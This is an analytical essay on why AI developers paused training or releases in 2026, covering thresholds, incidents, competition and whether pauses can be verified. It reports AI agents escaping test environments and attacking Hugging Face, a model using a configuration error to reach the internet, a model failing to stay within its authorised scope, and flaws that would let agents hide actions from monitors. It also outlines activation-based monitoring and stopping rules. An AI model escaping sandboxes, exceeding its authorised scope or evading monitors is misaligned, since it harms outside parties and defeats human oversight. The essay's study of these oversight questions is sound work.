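The threshold led OpenAI to begin restricting work 25 days before it was sure that Astra was at the Critical level, which is how a rule that requires caution when there is doubt should work. But the formal declaration stopped almost nothing, because OpenAI had already restarted the largest run and only some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI had also written the threshold, run the tests and judged the safeguards itself.

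Some training would probably have stopped even if Astra had tested well below the threshold. On 30 July, a week before OpenAI raised the possibility of a Critical model, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. It told Axios that the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach.

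### Incidents below the threshold

The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, led to a wider halt than Astra's test results did. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any task where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided task by task what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest planned runs were on hold.

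Astra played no part in the attack, and OpenAI had never placed an earlier model at the Critical level. Models can therefore cause a serious incident while below the level at which their developer has promised to halt. The research environment involved was poorly protected. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had not been monitoring every research run that used tools.

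OpenAI has since adopted a stopping rule based on what a model does instead of how capable it is. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

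This rule avoids much of the trouble with capability thresholds, because nobody has to decide how capable a model is before stopping it, and an unclear result leads to a pause. But the rule can take effect only after a model has begun to misbehave, and only if the monitoring detects the misbehaviour. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by the work it covers.

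On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again. To find other weaknesses, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which OpenAI repaired. The company said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

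OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a fairly modest standard, since it allows for routes that are hard to use or that the monitors would catch. The finding is still useful because it came from an active search for weaknesses, which is stronger evidence than a period without incidents.

Anthropic had a similar reason for stopping. It suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments after four of its models reached outside computer systems during safety tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The pause lasted several weeks, according to the company's post of 31 August.

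### Stops without an incident

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the only known case from 2026 in which a developer held back a release mainly because of an alignment test.

The result is surprising because less than a month earlier OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, partly because it was much better at staying within its scope. A good alignment result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the version number suggests a small update. OpenAI may never release this version, and thezvi was already looking ahead to a 6.2 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

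Anthropic's last delay of the year came at an earlier stage of development, before pretraining began. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He adds that the decision did not follow an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred.

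Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the time to improve security. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, and is now moving more than 100 others. This second group is about 2 per cent of the roughly 5,300 people the company employed in September, but it includes senior technical leaders whose absence will probably slow other work disproportionately.

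A developer that stops before pretraining, rather than later, has the advantage of not yet having a more capable model that staff want to use or thieves want to steal, so it can finish the security work before there is anything new to protect. But the delay doesn't limit Anthropic's existing models, which the company can keep improving through reinforcement learning.

### Which triggers dominate

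The eleven stops can be sorted by their main trigger.

| Main trigger | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 4 | OpenAI's July halt, two-week training pause and September pause; Anthropic's pause of riskier training environments |
| Gap in safeguards | 4 | Mythos Preview; the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5; OpenAI's largest run; Anthropic's pretraining delay |
| Preset capability line | 1 | Astra |
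| Alignment test | 1 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Unclear | 1 | Meta's Muse model |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its abilities, though not under a preset threshold, and released a similar model to the public once the filters were ready. OpenAI put its largest run on hold after the July incident, but kept it on hold to test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. Incidents and gaps in safeguards would still be the main triggers if either case were moved to another row.

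Developers can act on an incident more easily than on a test score because an incident has a known date and victim, and staff don't need to agree on what it implies about the model's abilities. Gaps in safeguards are also fairly easy to recognise, because a company can inspect its own network much more directly than it can measure whether a model would help a novice build a weapon.

Preset thresholds can be useful even though they account for few pauses, because a developer that sees one coming may prepare and never need to pause. When OpenAI's models approached the High level for biology in June 2025, the company strengthened its safeguards and expanded its testing. Its rules did not require it to halt development at that level. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a less encouraging case, because the company reached it without having decided what should follow.

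Eleven stops are too few to support precise conclusions. They are also not independent, because several of OpenAI's stops go back to the same incident and ten of the eleven come from two companies. Even if they were independent, one threshold-triggered stop in eleven would be compatible with preset thresholds causing anywhere from 0.2 to 41 per cent of all stops.

The sample also depends on what companies chose to disclose. An attack on another company is hard to hide, but a developer that quietly delays a model after a bad test result may never tell anyone. Incidents could therefore look like more common triggers than they are. Outsiders also don't know how often a test gave cause for concern and the developer carried on, so they can't work out how reliably a bad result leads to a stop.

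### Rivals that carry on

Other companies kept releasing models while OpenAI was paused. Reuters reported the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. According to 9to5Google, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed, and restricted access to it at first. thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available afterwards.

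These companies had trained the models before OpenAI stopped, so the releases aren't evidence that they took advantage of the pause. Any loss to OpenAI would come later, from a slight delay to its next models. The releases were still awkward for supporters of a slower pace, because Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive had called for one. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed its own Muse model.

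Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped alone anyway, which the simple version of this argument doesn't explain. One explanation is that the stops were short. If American companies are about three months apart, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of the leader's advantage, and a six-week delay nearly half. A brief pause to improve security may also be in a company's own interest, because another attack by its own models could drive away customers and bring lawsuits or new rules. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect a company to stop alone for a year.

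The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI could keep stronger safeguards than its competitor and still fall well below its own original standard.

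In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors do. By thezvi's reading of its prospectus, the company will host embedded evaluators on its own, but the rest of its plan for pacing has to apply to the whole industry. He also points out that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The pretraining delay is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a setback when its rivals don't, at least for six weeks.

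OpenAI says companies need shared standards. It says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable rules. It says this is why it published its perplexity scores despite their commercial sensitivity. The same lack of information makes its adjustment clause hard to apply, because OpenAI would need to know a rival's safeguards before deciding whether its own could be weaker.

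Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting, Altman also discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement could be difficult. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was more direct. He compared the expected acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said developers must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

### Pauses that outsiders can't check

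OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the meantime, anyone relying on the company's public statements would have thought the pause was still in force, and by 23 October would have counted 33 days instead of 11.

The repairs are also hard to verify. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

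Tests of later models also can't distinguish a company that paused briefly from one that only claimed to. If time horizons double every four months, an 11-day pause lowers the next model's horizon by about 6 per cent, a two-week pause by 8 per cent, and a six-week delay by 21 per cent, all well within METR's margins of error.

Anthropic's delay is better documented than most because the company told investors about it. In its prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new base model. It warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so the filing is stronger evidence of the delay than an essay would be.

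The two accounts appear to describe the same delay but don't match exactly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus attributed the delay to protecting the weights from theft. The essay adds alignment as a reason and puts the length at six weeks or more. Anthropic may have extended the delay and found more uses for it, or Amodei may have given a fuller explanation. Preventing theft also protects the company's most valuable property, so Anthropic might have delayed training for commercial reasons even if it had no concern about dangerous AI.

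Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use the time and compute for later training, as part of its normal cycle. The question is reasonable given the company's finances. thezvi quotes a report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud-computing agreements over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them. Anthropic therefore has good reason to use that capacity for something else during a delay, so an outsider who saw busy data centres could not tell whether frontier development had slowed.

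Other commenters thought a false claim was unlikely. Jacob Young argued that an employee would expose Anthropic if it used the announcement as cover for racing ahead, and Afterimage argued that lying would lose the company trust for very little gain. These are good reasons to believe that pretraining is starting later than planned. They help less in judging how much the delay slows Anthropic down, because an employee can truthfully confirm the new date without knowing how much progress will come from other work in the meantime.

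Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions, and thought the companies were still not using the extra time to introduce serious preventive controls. OpenAI has said it will involve outside organisations as it revises its rules, and both companies have promised to host embedded evaluators.

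An evaluator could check a pause fairly easily with access to the company's training schedule and records of its chip use. The schedule would have to predate the announcement of the pause, so that the evaluator could see which runs the company had really postponed. The chip records would show whether the computing capacity had gone to safety work, to customers or to another way of making the models more capable.
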